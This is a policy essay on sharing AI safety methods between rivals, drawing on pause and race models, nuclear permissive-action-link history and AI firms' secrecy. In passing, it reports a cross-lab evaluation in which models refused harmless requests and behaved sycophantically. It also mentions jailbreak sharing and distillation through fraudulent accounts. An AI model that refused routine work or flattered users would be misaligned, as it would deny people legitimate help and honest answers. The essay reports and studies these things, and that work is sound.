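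The benefit of a pause by both countries depends on whether the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes. The main version of Gan's model assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the first reaches an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that AI can help to contain the other country's. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent in a full race to 7 percent. If the follower's danger continues until it finishes too, the same pause leaves the chance at 79 percent. The case for sharing safety research grows stronger as it becomes more likely that the follower's AI will still be dangerous after the leader finishes.

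Gan also shows how shared safety research could help two rivals keep an agreement to pause. Each is tempted to resume in secret. Monitoring can deter this if it is likely enough to catch the cheat while the other side can still respond. The response time shrinks during the pause, from 12 months at the start to 5.74 after two years, because chips accumulate and a cheat could catch up faster. Monitoring then has to be more intensive, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. In Gan's main example, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.89 months, so it holds until month 18.9.

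Gan uses his simulation to estimate that the chance of catastrophe under cooperation would fall from 10 to 6.8 percent if both countries agreed to do the same safety research during the pause and could verify it. Both would then gain more from keeping the agreement, so they would be less tempted to cheat and would pay for more monitoring. A response time of 5.44 months is enough, and the agreement holds until month 25.5.

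This is a real benefit from matching safety work, but Gan assumes that the research doesn't make the follower's AI more capable, which amounts to setting G to zero in Grieco's formula. If the research also helped the follower catch up, the response time would shrink faster, which could cancel some or all of the extra months. The result supports sharing research that is hard to convert into capability, but it doesn't cover the kinds that worry RAND.

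A larger shared danger can also make an agreement harder to keep. Gan repeats the calculation with a much higher chance of catastrophe, 80 percent if the race begins at once. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4.

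#### Secrecy and trust

In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, the danger depends only on the more advanced of two firms, so a laggard's carelessness does no harm until it takes the lead. That may be a reasonable assumption for loss of control over the most capable systems, but it fits crime poorly, because an AI system that is six months old may be good enough for criminals. Both kinds of harm therefore give Washington a reason to care about Chinese AI safety, but only crime gives it a reason to care about the safety of systems well behind its own.

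In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also let firms keep new models secret for a time. A firm that breaks an arrangement to keep pace with safety research can then build a lead before its rival notices, so the arrangement lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough. With the profit rates of 2 and 1 from the earlier example, safety research at half the maximum speed, and a discount rate of 3, their equation gives a maximum secrecy period of 0.61 units of time when the disaster rate is 0.9, and 0.27 when it is 0.75. If the disaster rate is 1 or more, the arrangement lasts regardless of how long the secrecy period is.

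If a shared method lowered the danger from 0.9 to 0.75, the maximum level of secrecy at which restraint could last would fall by more than half. Two governments that exchanged such a method would need to know more about each other's unreleased models, which is the information they are least willing to give.

A common danger gives both sides a reason to stop, but distrust can keep them from doing so. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that suspect their rival of being the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and when trust is high, two sensible firms rarely race forever. Being able to see sooner that a rival has stopped can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

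### Where interests meet and where they part

Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First*, an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, that American and Chinese interests align on the best and worst outcomes AI could bring. Neither country wants superintelligent systems to escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. Between these extremes, they write, the two countries' interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power.

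Grieco's formula gives a similar result for the worst case. If a method would spare each country a harm of 1,000 and give the rival 4 in power, the sharer should accept unless k exceeds 250. But the harm must be multiplied by the chance that the method prevents it. If that chance is one in a thousand, the expected harm avoided is 1, and the sharer should refuse if k exceeds 0.25. Two officials who agree that extinction would be terrible for everyone can therefore disagree about sharing because one thinks it far less likely than the other does.

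The incidents of 2025 and 2026 all fall in the middle range. Their harm was limited and unevenly spread, and in the espionage campaign one side's loss was the other's gain. They are therefore weaker evidence for a common interest than people who cite them tend to suppose. They may still be evidence about the extremes. Avcioglu reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", and anyone who agrees should raise their estimates of how likely a far worse accident is and how valuable a safer rival would be.

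Brundage and Werner think safety and capabilities are too closely entwined for the two countries to share all safety work and compete on all capabilities. They also suggest that if the United States clearly led on safety and shared what it learned where appropriate, its AI products might become more attractive abroad, a benefit the simple formula omits. If this benefit were worth 1 in the original example, the United States would gain 4 and China 7, and the threshold for k would rise from 0.75 to 1.33. Brundage and Werner support the idea with the example of the space race, when the United States led international projects such as the satellite organization Intelsat, but they offer no evidence about AI customers.

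They also want the American government to pay for repairing flaws in open-source software on a large scale, which would avoid many of the problems with sharing safeguards. Repaired software resists an attacker whether or not the attacker's model still has its safeguards. The repairs protect American companies from Chinese spies as well as criminals, and Beijing doesn't have to adopt anything. Chinese organizations that run the same software would be safer too, and American intelligence agencies would lose some of their ways into Chinese networks.

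## Nuclear safety technology shared with and withheld from rivals

The closest precedent for sharing AI safety research with a rival is American help in making other countries' nuclear weapons safer. An unauthorized launch could have killed as many Americans as a deliberate one, so the United States had reason to want rivals' weapons under firm control. It also had to consider whether better control would make a rival more dangerous. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study compares four cases in which American officials had to decide whether to share nuclear safety technology, involving the Soviet Union (1961–1963), China (1990–1999), Pakistan (1998–2003) and Russia (1994–2007).

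Much of the argument was about the coded locks known as permissive action links (PALs). An article in War on the Rocks describes a PAL as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms, meant to keep weapons safe in transit and storage. It protects against a thief or a rogue officer, but it does nothing once a government has sent out the codes, and it doesn't make the explosion any larger. The first PALs were fairly simple locks. Later ones sit deep inside the weapon and disable it after several wrong attempts. Fitting one of these requires detailed knowledge of how the warhead works, so any foreigner who helps will learn a good deal about it too.

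### Locks for Moscow and Islamabad

American officials considered telling the Soviet Union about PALs soon after they began installing them. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons based in NATO countries in June 1962, and that December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in Michigan. Some officials objected to helping the Soviets because they feared that a Soviet government confident in its controls would put its forces on full alert more readily. This was close to the modern relative-gains objection, since forces on full alert are both more likely to cause an accident and more useful for intimidating an opponent. The United States shared the basic designs despite these objections.

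Evidence that the fear came true is hard to find. Soviet missiles spent more time ready to fire from the late 1960s, but the locks probably explain this less well than Moscow's acquisition of missiles that could stand fuelled in their silos. The Soviets also developed their own controls, and outsiders can't say how much these owed to the American designs. To settle the matter, a historian would have to know what Soviet leaders would have done in each crisis without the locks.

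Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 made Washington worry that terrorists might steal one. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and other items to help secure Pakistan's arsenal. The administration had not supplied permissive action links (PALs).

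The political scientist Peter Feaver argued against supplying Pakistan with locks for its nuclear weapons. Analysts believed that Pakistan kept its weapons disassembled, with the nuclear core stored separately, and Feaver thought it was better to leave them that way because a thief who stole only part of a weapon couldn't set it off. Locks are most useful on complete weapons, so a general who had them might feel able to assemble his weapons and move them closer to India. Feaver's argument concerns risk compensation, not relative power, because Pakistan was never going to overtake the United States. An American who cared only about preventing a nuclear explosion could accept it.

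Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have coded locks designed in Pakistan. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range battlefield missile that it would probably have to send towards the front early in a war. Withholding American locks may therefore not have prevented something close to the deployment that Feaver feared. But outsiders cannot be sure how Pakistan stores its warheads in peacetime, or whether American locks would have led it to deploy such missiles sooner.

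### Why a transfer can fail when both sides want it

Ding attributes the different outcomes as much to the complexity of the devices as to strategy. A government could pass on the idea of an early PAL in a few pages. More complex devices require tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Sharing it takes repeated contact between the two countries' weapons scientists, and each side has to trust the other not to use the contact for spying. A transfer can therefore fail even when both governments want it.

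China's weapons programme shows how hard tacit knowledge is to pass on. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that China regards the loss of this knowledge between generations as its greatest long-term vulnerability now that it no longer conducts full nuclear tests. Its weapons academy set up a graduate school partly to prevent this loss, and the school had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. If scientists need years of training inside the academy to learn from their predecessors, a few visits from foreigners will teach them much less.

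Recipients also had reasons to refuse. Letting foreign engineers help fit a lock to a warhead could reveal how the warhead arms, which is a greater risk for a small nuclear power that depends on hiding its weapons than for a large one. The lock might also contain a back door. According to the New York Times, Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads could include a secret "kill switch". The suspicion was reasonable, and American assurances could hardly have removed it, because the United States would have denied installing a switch whether or not it had.

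Russia in the 1990s was the most favourable case for sharing. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, began visiting Russian weapons institutes in 1992, when they were short of money and morale. In December 1994 the American and Russian governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Hecker says the two sides collaborated as peers. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so each had plenty to learn from the other and neither had to accept being only the student.

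Congress wrote the relative-gains objection into the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid for much of the American help with securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The act required the president to certify that a recipient was committed to forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defence needs. Critics still complained that the aid freed Russian money for new weapons. Russia did modernize its nuclear forces later, but by then its oil and gas revenue far exceeded the aid. Cooperation became harder to sustain as Russia recovered and relations worsened, and Moscow ended most of the remaining nuclear security work in late 2014.

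### Los Alamos and Mianyang

China had asked for PALs by the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, the first Westerner to do so, and his hosts asked him to take the request to Washington. According to Hecker, Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

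American weapons scientists got another chance a decade later. In a paper written for the department in May 1994, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at one point of the conventional explosive might have produced a nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such an accident less likely. Hecker's team guessed that China might by then have had Russian help with PALs. Whether Chinese warheads have PALs today is still not public.

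That October Hecker took four colleagues to China's weapons academy in Mianyang, and he later recommended weapons safety as one of four areas for cooperation. The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies and offices supervised it. By his account, most of Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The two countries' laboratories held workshops from 1996, and in June 1998 they held a week-long demonstration in Beijing of ways to guard and account for nuclear material.

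Hecker's memoir also contains good evidence for the sceptics. Chinese scientists told the visitors that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. While the Americans were in Mianyang that week, the academy carried out a test at Lop Nur without Hecker's knowledge. He cites a 2025 book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who says the test demonstrated the main principles of a more advanced warhead that would later allow China to put several warheads on one missile. A test in July 1996 did demonstrate less sensitive explosives. But the same short series of tests made Chinese warheads lighter and smaller as well as safer, so an American adviser would have struggled to help with safety alone.

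China also wanted something different from what Washington was willing to share. Hu Side, a former head of the academy, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. The academy was more interested in fundamental science, which it could improve at lower cost through cooperation. Hecker thinks the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets, because secrets soon go out of date. He offers this as an answer to the charge that China built its arsenal by theft. A critic of sharing could reply that this motive makes the exchanges look worse, since friendly visits are an excellent way to learn how an institution works, and nobody can take that knowledge back.

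### The Cox Report

In 1998 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. It later also investigated possible espionage at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had shown the CIA that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. In January 1999 the committee concluded in a then-classified report that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

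A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found a more limited loss. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably speeded up parts of its programme. But it thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no resulting change in the forces China had deployed so far. The panel also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, noting their potential value for safety and weapons control. Hecker says the government ignored this advice. Brandt and Hecker write in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023) that the Cox committee accused China of using the exchange programme for intelligence, that independent experts disputed this, and that China's weapons establishment then suspended direct contact with the American laboratories.

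In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to China to propose resuming contact. The attempt failed because General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research, wanted a letter that called the past cooperation "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. In terms of Grieco's formula, they disputed whether the American gain, V, had been above zero, so the size of the gap between the two countries' gains hardly mattered. The Obama administration did not state in writing that the cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial either.

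Qian had personal reasons for insisting. Hu told Hecker that many people in China believed the Cox Report, and that even family and friends of the country's weapons pioneers were inclined to think the pioneers had stolen their achievements. Accepting help from a rival can damage a recipient's reputation at home as well as abroad. Chinese AI researchers who are proud of their own models might also dislike a safety agreement that presented them as students of American laboratories.

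### What ending the exchanges achieved

Ending the exchanges did not keep China's weapons programme weak. Hecker describes an academy that now employs 23,000 people and has facilities similar to the main American ones, though some still lag. China's arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to perhaps 600. He also found from published Russian sources that Chinese and Russian weapons institutes have worked together since 1992. They concentrated on science relevant to weapons and seldom mentioned security, safety or the protection of materials. If those sources are representative, ending the American exchanges left China with a partner that cared much less about safety than the Americans did.

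The United States also lost information. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 had connections to American intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew it. Such visits could miss a lot. Hecker, for example, knew nothing about the October 1994 test while he was in Mianyang. But after 1999 the laboratories had hardly any direct view of the Chinese weapons programme.

Civilian cooperation continued, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese agencies improved physical protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. It is less clear how much of this helped to secure the weapons complex. Hecker says in one place that the Americans are unsure how much the complex adopted, and in another that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. He championed the programme, so his more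 cautious statement is probably more reliable.

His account cannot show what would have happened if the exchanges had continued. China might have built the same arsenal with better safety, or built it sooner. The account does show that refusing to share was a poor way to preserve a lead over a country with the money and scientists to catch up by itself. He argues that Washington should protect the technologies in which it still leads, but that advancing faster than competitors matters more than slowing them down.

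Later programmes tried to avoid the problem by changing the subject matter. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford researchers worked with Chinese experts on how terrorists might obtain and use radioactive material, and what a security system would need to do to stop them. Brandt and Hecker explain that this largely avoided concerns about intellectual property, and that China could already build whatever devices it thought essential. Even this kind of contact is now rare. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although American and Chinese experts met near Beijing in July 2026. RAND concludes from the PAL case that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, which is a reason to hold such meetings before there is anything to share.

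### Trust, law or politics

The most obvious alternative to Ding's emphasis on technical complexity and trust is that governments help each other when relations are good, but this explains only some of the cases. It fits Russia in the 1990s. It doesn't explain why Washington described its locks to Moscow within a few months of the Cuban missile crisis, or why it excluded warhead safety from its cooperation with China in the mid-1990s, when some American officials were keen to engage Beijing.

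Law may also explain why the United States shared safety technology with some states and not others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist in 1962, so it could not have stopped the transfer to Moscow. The treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from helping other states make nuclear weapons. That restriction covers help to Pakistan, but the treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested a bomb before 1967. The United States also exchanged warhead safety information with Russia while bound by the same treaty. The legal objection was therefore much stronger for Pakistan than for China, and in China's case officials may have used it to avoid sharing technology when they opposed doing so for other reasons.

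Strategic fear, which includes the relative-gains objection, explains some of the resistance to sharing but not the pattern of outcomes. American officials voiced it most directly about the Soviet Union, by far the most dangerous recipient, yet they shared the locks with it. Ding's explanation, which is based on the technology's complexity, fits that case well because early PALs were simple. But these locks, the simplest of the devices, were also the only one shared before the treaty existed. Four cases are too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

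### Which AI safety methods resemble a PAL

Advocates of sharing AI safety research like the PAL example because an ideal PAL would spare both countries the same harm and give the recipient no extra power, leaving no relative gain to object to. The officials who worried about Soviet alerts pointed out that real locks fall short of this ideal, because a lock can make a weapon easier to use without adding to its explosive power.

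That problem is larger for AI. A government benefits from a nuclear weapon mainly by having it and can go decades without firing it, whereas an AI system is useful only when it runs, so anything that makes people willing to run it more often makes it more valuable. Still, some AI safety methods are much closer to a PAL than others.

| AI safety method | Nearest nuclear counterpart | What a rival might gain besides safety |
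|---|---|---|
| Requiring several officials to approve the use of a dangerous model | A PAL | Confidence to keep such models in service |
| Protecting a model's weights from theft | Guarding and accounting for nuclear material | Better protection against American spies |
| Filters on a model that the developer hosts | A PAL, in part | Regulatory approval and more cautious customers |
| Lessons about isolating models during tests | Rules for handling warheads | Probably little |
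| Training that makes agents more reliable | A lighter, safer warhead | More useful work from the same model |

The approval system is the closest parallel. Suppose a Chinese ministry has a model that can break into well-defended networks. Requiring two officials to unlock it would stop an employee from using it for private gain without making it better at hacking. Beijing would want the lock to protect its own authority, as the Soviet leadership presumably did. The 1962 objection applies almost unchanged, because a ministry that trusted the lock might put the model on more computers.

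Filters such as Anthropic's classifiers are a looser match for permissive action links (PALs). A PAL enforces the owner's wishes against everyone else, while a filter restricts what customers can do, which the owner may care about less. Users can also hand out copies of an open-weight model without its safeguards, but nobody could hand out copies of a Soviet warhead without its lock.

Protecting model weights resembles the area of nuclear cooperation in which the United States and China went furthest. Both governments want to keep criminals from stealing dangerous models, and the methods are largely ordinary computer security and access rules. But most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so cooperation on guarding weights would matter mainly for closed and government-run systems. Those are the systems that each country's intelligence agencies would least want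 the other to secure better.

Training that makes agents more reliable has little in common with a PAL. It changes the system itself, as the Chinese tests of the 1990s changed the warhead, so the recipient gets a system that is both safer and more useful. The same is true of training on human feedback, so the PAL analogy doesn't support sharing either method.

AI methods also pass between rivals more easily than complex nuclear devices do. DeepSeek adopted constitutional AI from Anthropic's published work, apparently without any long exchange of staff between the two companies. If Ding is right, the need for trust limited how much nuclear safety technology governments could share, even when they wanted to. That limit is much weaker for a method that engineers can learn from a paper. A rival may therefore gain the safety benefit sooner, along with any commercial or military advantage that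 comes with it. Running dangerous tests without losing control of the model probably depends more on experience, so it may be the part of AI safety that is hardest to learn from written guidance.

A Chinese company would have good reason to suspect a back door in a finished classifier from an American laboratory, because examining a trained model doesn't reliably reveal everything it might do. The company could avoid most of this danger by using the published method to train its own classifier on its own data. Pakistan could not have built a modern PAL from a published description, so it had no similarly easy option. Where Washington decides that a method is safe to share, Beijing would usually find published instructions more acceptable than a finished product.

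Outsiders can also check whether some shared AI safeguards are working, because anyone with access to a Chinese company's chatbot can try to jailbreak it. By contrast, the American public still doesn't know whether Chinese warheads have PALs, more than forty years after China asked for them. But Washington would learn nothing from jailbreaking chatbots about the models that China's armed forces use, which worry RAND most.

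## Safety methods as trade secrets among AI firms

The United States government controlled the designs for its coded locks, so its officials could decide whether to describe them to Moscow. But companies own much of the AI safety research that Washington might want to share with Beijing, and they keep some of it from one another. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, write that companies like Anthropic, where they work, do a significant fraction of the research on testing models for alignment, and either don't publish it or publish it late.

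### What a safety method is worth to a company

Besides winning over cautious customers and regulators, a method that makes a model more dependable can reduce the cost of checking the model's work. Suppose a bank's AI system handles a million messages a month, its filter wrongly flags 1 percent of them, and each wrong flag takes $2 of staff time to review. A filter that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent would save the bank $18,000 a month, and the developer could charge for part of that saving.

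Too much caution can lose customers as well. Bowman and colleagues tested models in extreme scenarios, with Claude as the judge. OpenAI's o3 refused harmless requests in about 4 percent of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in less than 1 percent. In one scenario, o3 was a cybersecurity assistant and refused even to review a requirements document. A company that can train a model to refuse bomb recipes without refusing routine work has a selling point, although it is unclear how many customers choose a model for that reason.

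When companies compete, a method may be profitable only while one of them has it. Suppose two companies each sell the same service to 50 customers for $10, which is what it costs them, and one discovers a method that saves $1 per customer. If it keeps the method secret, it earns at least $50. If it shares the method, the companies can undercut each other until the price reaches $9, and neither earns anything. The discoverer refuses to share even though it cares only about its own profit, which means that k, the weight on relative gains in Grieco's formula, is zero.

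The discoverer may gain from sharing its method if an accident at the other company would hurt the discoverer too. For example, if the accident would cost the discoverer $1,000 in lost business, sharing pays when it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 5 percentage points.

### Why companies publish anyway

One company's accident can damage the whole industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on all frontier laboratories to slow down. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he cited OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as a sign that the industry's safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI's failure had become an argument for restraining its competitors too, so they had a commercial interest in how OpenAI runs its tests.

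Companies also publish to attract researchers. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says he left Google DeepMind after seven years because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He studies attacks on AI models and thinks research on their flaws should be open by default. He moved to Anthropic, which he says understands that safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage and so publishes its safety research, though not how it trains its best models. He acknowledges that he received assurances about his work that others might not get. Less than six months later, he co-authored Bowman's report on unpublished and delayed work at companies like Anthropic, so the line between safety and commercial research is less clear in practice than he had hoped.

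There is weaker evidence that secrecy makes it harder for DeepMind to attract and keep staff more generally. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder says the decline coincided with stricter publication rules. But current and former staff also blamed low morale, competitors' large cash offers, and the appeal of shares in companies that had yet to go public, any of which could have caused much of the decline.

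Publishing can also give a company influence over how others measure safety. Anthropic has released several of its tests, including SHADE-Arena, and says it wants to help establish best practices. A developer whose tests become standard has a head start, because it already knows how its own models score and has helped decide what counts as dangerous behaviour. Publishing also makes a company's safety claims easier to believe, since outsiders can repeat the tests.

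### What they share and what they keep back

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its service's filters so that the other's tests would run, and they exchanged results before publishing them in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users plan attacks or make drugs. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

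Each company got a free examination by a competitor with an incentive to find faults, and Bowman and colleagues say OpenAI's results showed them limitations of their own models. Neither company gave up much in return, because the models were already on sale and Anthropic's researchers couldn't run tests that needed access to OpenAI's private reasoning text. By the time the results came out, OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better on problems such as sycophancy. According to VentureBeat, the companies said the exercise would also help business customers choose between models.

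A more regular exchange takes place through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that members agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, about threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

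Members of the Frontier Model Forum can use the information they receive only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a member may use it to create training data that corrects a known safety gap. The Forum does not explain how it would detect or punish a member that used the information to build a better product.

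The agreement seems to work partly because it covers information with little commercial value. A jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on ChatGPT, and a warning about it helps OpenAI stop an attacker without making ChatGPT much more useful to honest customers. The three categories do not include methods for making agents more reliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and have used them to make their models safer. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the models have become.

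DeepMind has become more restrictive about publishing its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", which introduced the design behind today's language models. DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to publishing research.

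These rules may affect safety research more than other work, because safety researchers look for weaknesses in products. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work that made Google's models look weaker and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Publishing the work about OpenAI would have helped DeepMind compete, but it may have feared that OpenAI would do the same to it. If so, competition can suppress research on weaknesses in rivals' models as well as in a company's own.

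### The dispute over distillation

A competitor can also learn from a company's product without reading its research. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the answers. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

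Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model when training its own models, having Claude grade answers against written criteria. DeepSeek was already using constitutional AI, a method it got from an Anthropic paper. If the accusation is true, using Claude also gave DeepSeek a better judge for its training.

Anthropic argues that models trained by distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, though it reports no tests of the three companies' models. If Anthropic is right, distillation gives a rival the capability without the safeguards, the opposite of what an American official would want from sharing safety research. Anthropic now shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. American companies can easily cooperate on this because they all want to stop distillation.

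The line between theft and normal practice is unclear. Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. It also reports that Chinese developers have asked Beijing's industry regulator where the line is. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

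An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What competition law allows

American companies that want to share safety methods also have to consider antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrict competition. The law probably allows most technical sharing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could normally exchange technical information about cyberattacks, which is very different from information about prices, output or strategy. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same reasoning could cover jailbreaks, malicious uses and incident reports, but that discussions of release dates, capabilities,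 training investment and the pace of development carry more antitrust risk.

Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies are asking whether the waiver would strengthen the largest firms. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". If a small group of firms shared a valuable safety method but kept it from newer companies, that could give the waiver's critics some support.

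Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, has suggested that existing law is sufficient and invited laboratories to bring him their concerns. The two agencies are revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Official guidance would reassure companies about the agencies, but it would not bind private plaintiffs. A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development and claimed that paying subscribers could suffer, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

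Antitrust law is therefore most permissive about exchanging warnings and strictest about agreements on the pace of research. In Gan's model, a common rule on pace reduced the chance of catastrophe far more than extra safety work did, so antitrust law may discourage the cooperation that would help most. Washington and Beijing could agree on a pace without breaking antitrust law, but they would have nobody to enforce the agreement.

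### How firms differ from states

Companies have better ways than states to deal with unequal gains. In the example of the two companies, the discoverer could license its method to its competitor for $1 per customer. The competitor's costs would stay at $10, and so would the price. The discoverer would keep its $50, earn another $50 in fees and have a safer competitor. If the competitor used the method without paying, the discoverer could sue. States can also offer compensation, but they lack an agreed price for a safety method and a court that can make the other side pay.

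Licensing a secret method is difficult because a buyer can't easily judge what the method is worth without seeing it, and a competitor that has seen it may no longer need to buy it. In the example, customers also lose the $1 they would have saved if the discoverer had given the method away.

Powell says a state has reason to worry about a gap because its rival could use force against it, but a company that loses a contest rarely faces force. It can lose its customers and close, but its researchers can then work for the winner, and its shareholders may already own part of the winner. According to Zeki, a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic. The citizens of a defeated state have fewer ways to recover their losses.

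Companies therefore have less to fear from a gap than states do, but the example shows that they can still be very secretive, because losing a small advantage can eliminate a profit. They may guard a commercial method more closely than allied governments would guard a safety technique. Their secrets probably don't last as long, since staff who move to a competitor take their tacit knowledge with them. Fewer people move between American and Chinese laboratories, so it is easier to keep this know-how from China.

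OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models under a legal system that could punish a serious breach of trust. Their tests show that competitors can cooperate on safety when courts protect them, but give an American official only weak evidence that Chinese and American laboratories could do the same. Anthropic's complaint about distillation illustrates how hard abuse is to stop without such protection. The company can close fraudulent accounts, but new ones replaced those it banned, and it found one proxy network running more than 20,000 at once. It has called on policymakers to help.

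### When Washington wants to share a company's method

Suppose a company's secret method would spare the United States a harm of 3 if Chinese developers adopted it, but the company would lose sales worth 2 to those developers. The country as a whole would gain 1 from sharing. A government that was willing to share would still have to persuade the company, probably by paying it at least 2. Grieco's formula treats the state as a single actor, so it leaves out this conflict between the government and the company.

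Anthropic may worry more about its American competitors than about China. DeepSeek described its use of Anthropic's constitutional AI in a technical report. If it did the same with a secret Anthropic method, OpenAI and Google could read the report. Anthropic would then lose its advantage over the companies it competes with most directly, and a payment that covered only its losses to Chinese developers would be too small.

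Washington might try to share with Beijing information that companies had already given it. The Frontier Model Forum, which is exploring ways to share information with governments, warns that sharing quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or competitive disadvantage. If officials passed a company's confidential findings to Beijing, the company would have good reason to tell them less next time, and the government could lose warnings about dangers in American models.

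So far, Washington has acted mainly to stop companies' work from reaching China. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions and export restrictions over covert, large-scale distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft. Four months later he expected the American and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing models. Officials in Beijing might reasonably ask whether a Chinese company that licensed an American safety method could later face sanctions for using it in a way its owner disliked.

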